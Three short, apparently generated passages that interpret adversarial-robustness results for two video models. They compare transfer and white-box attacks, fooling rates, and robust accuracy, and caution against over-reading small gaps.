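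A fair comparison of the attack methods sets P against Q within the same column. P has the higher rate every time, though its two-point lead on C with unrelated surrogates is too small to mean much. With any surrogate allowed, P fools C on 186 videos and Q on 163. If P alone succeeds on 40 videos and Q alone on 17, P leads by 7 points, give or take 4.6, so it is the better method against C. The white-box rows should be left out of this comparison because that attacker has C's weights.

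A fair comparison of the models depends on which attacker the user expects. With unrelated surrogates, P fools C less often than D, 20% against 30%, and the interval for that gap is at most about ±7 points. Noise has about equally little effect on both, so general fragility doesn't explain the gap. The order reverses when the surrogate is the victim's own image model, which raises the fooling rate by 32 points on C and only 6 on D. C is therefore safer if attackers don't know which image model their target came from, and D is safer if they do. A leaderboard that used only C's image model as its surrogate would not have shown that the order depends on the attacker.

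P with any surrogate leaves C with a robust accuracy of 34% and D with 42%, but the white-box attack brings both below 2%. The transfer scores are therefore valid only as a measure of resistance to attackers who use downloaded image models, and neither model is robust at 8/255. The white-box test at 2/255 shows a larger difference, with upper limits on robust accuracy of 21% for C and 31% for D. Stronger attacks could lower these limits, so the tester should try them on D before calling it the more robust model.
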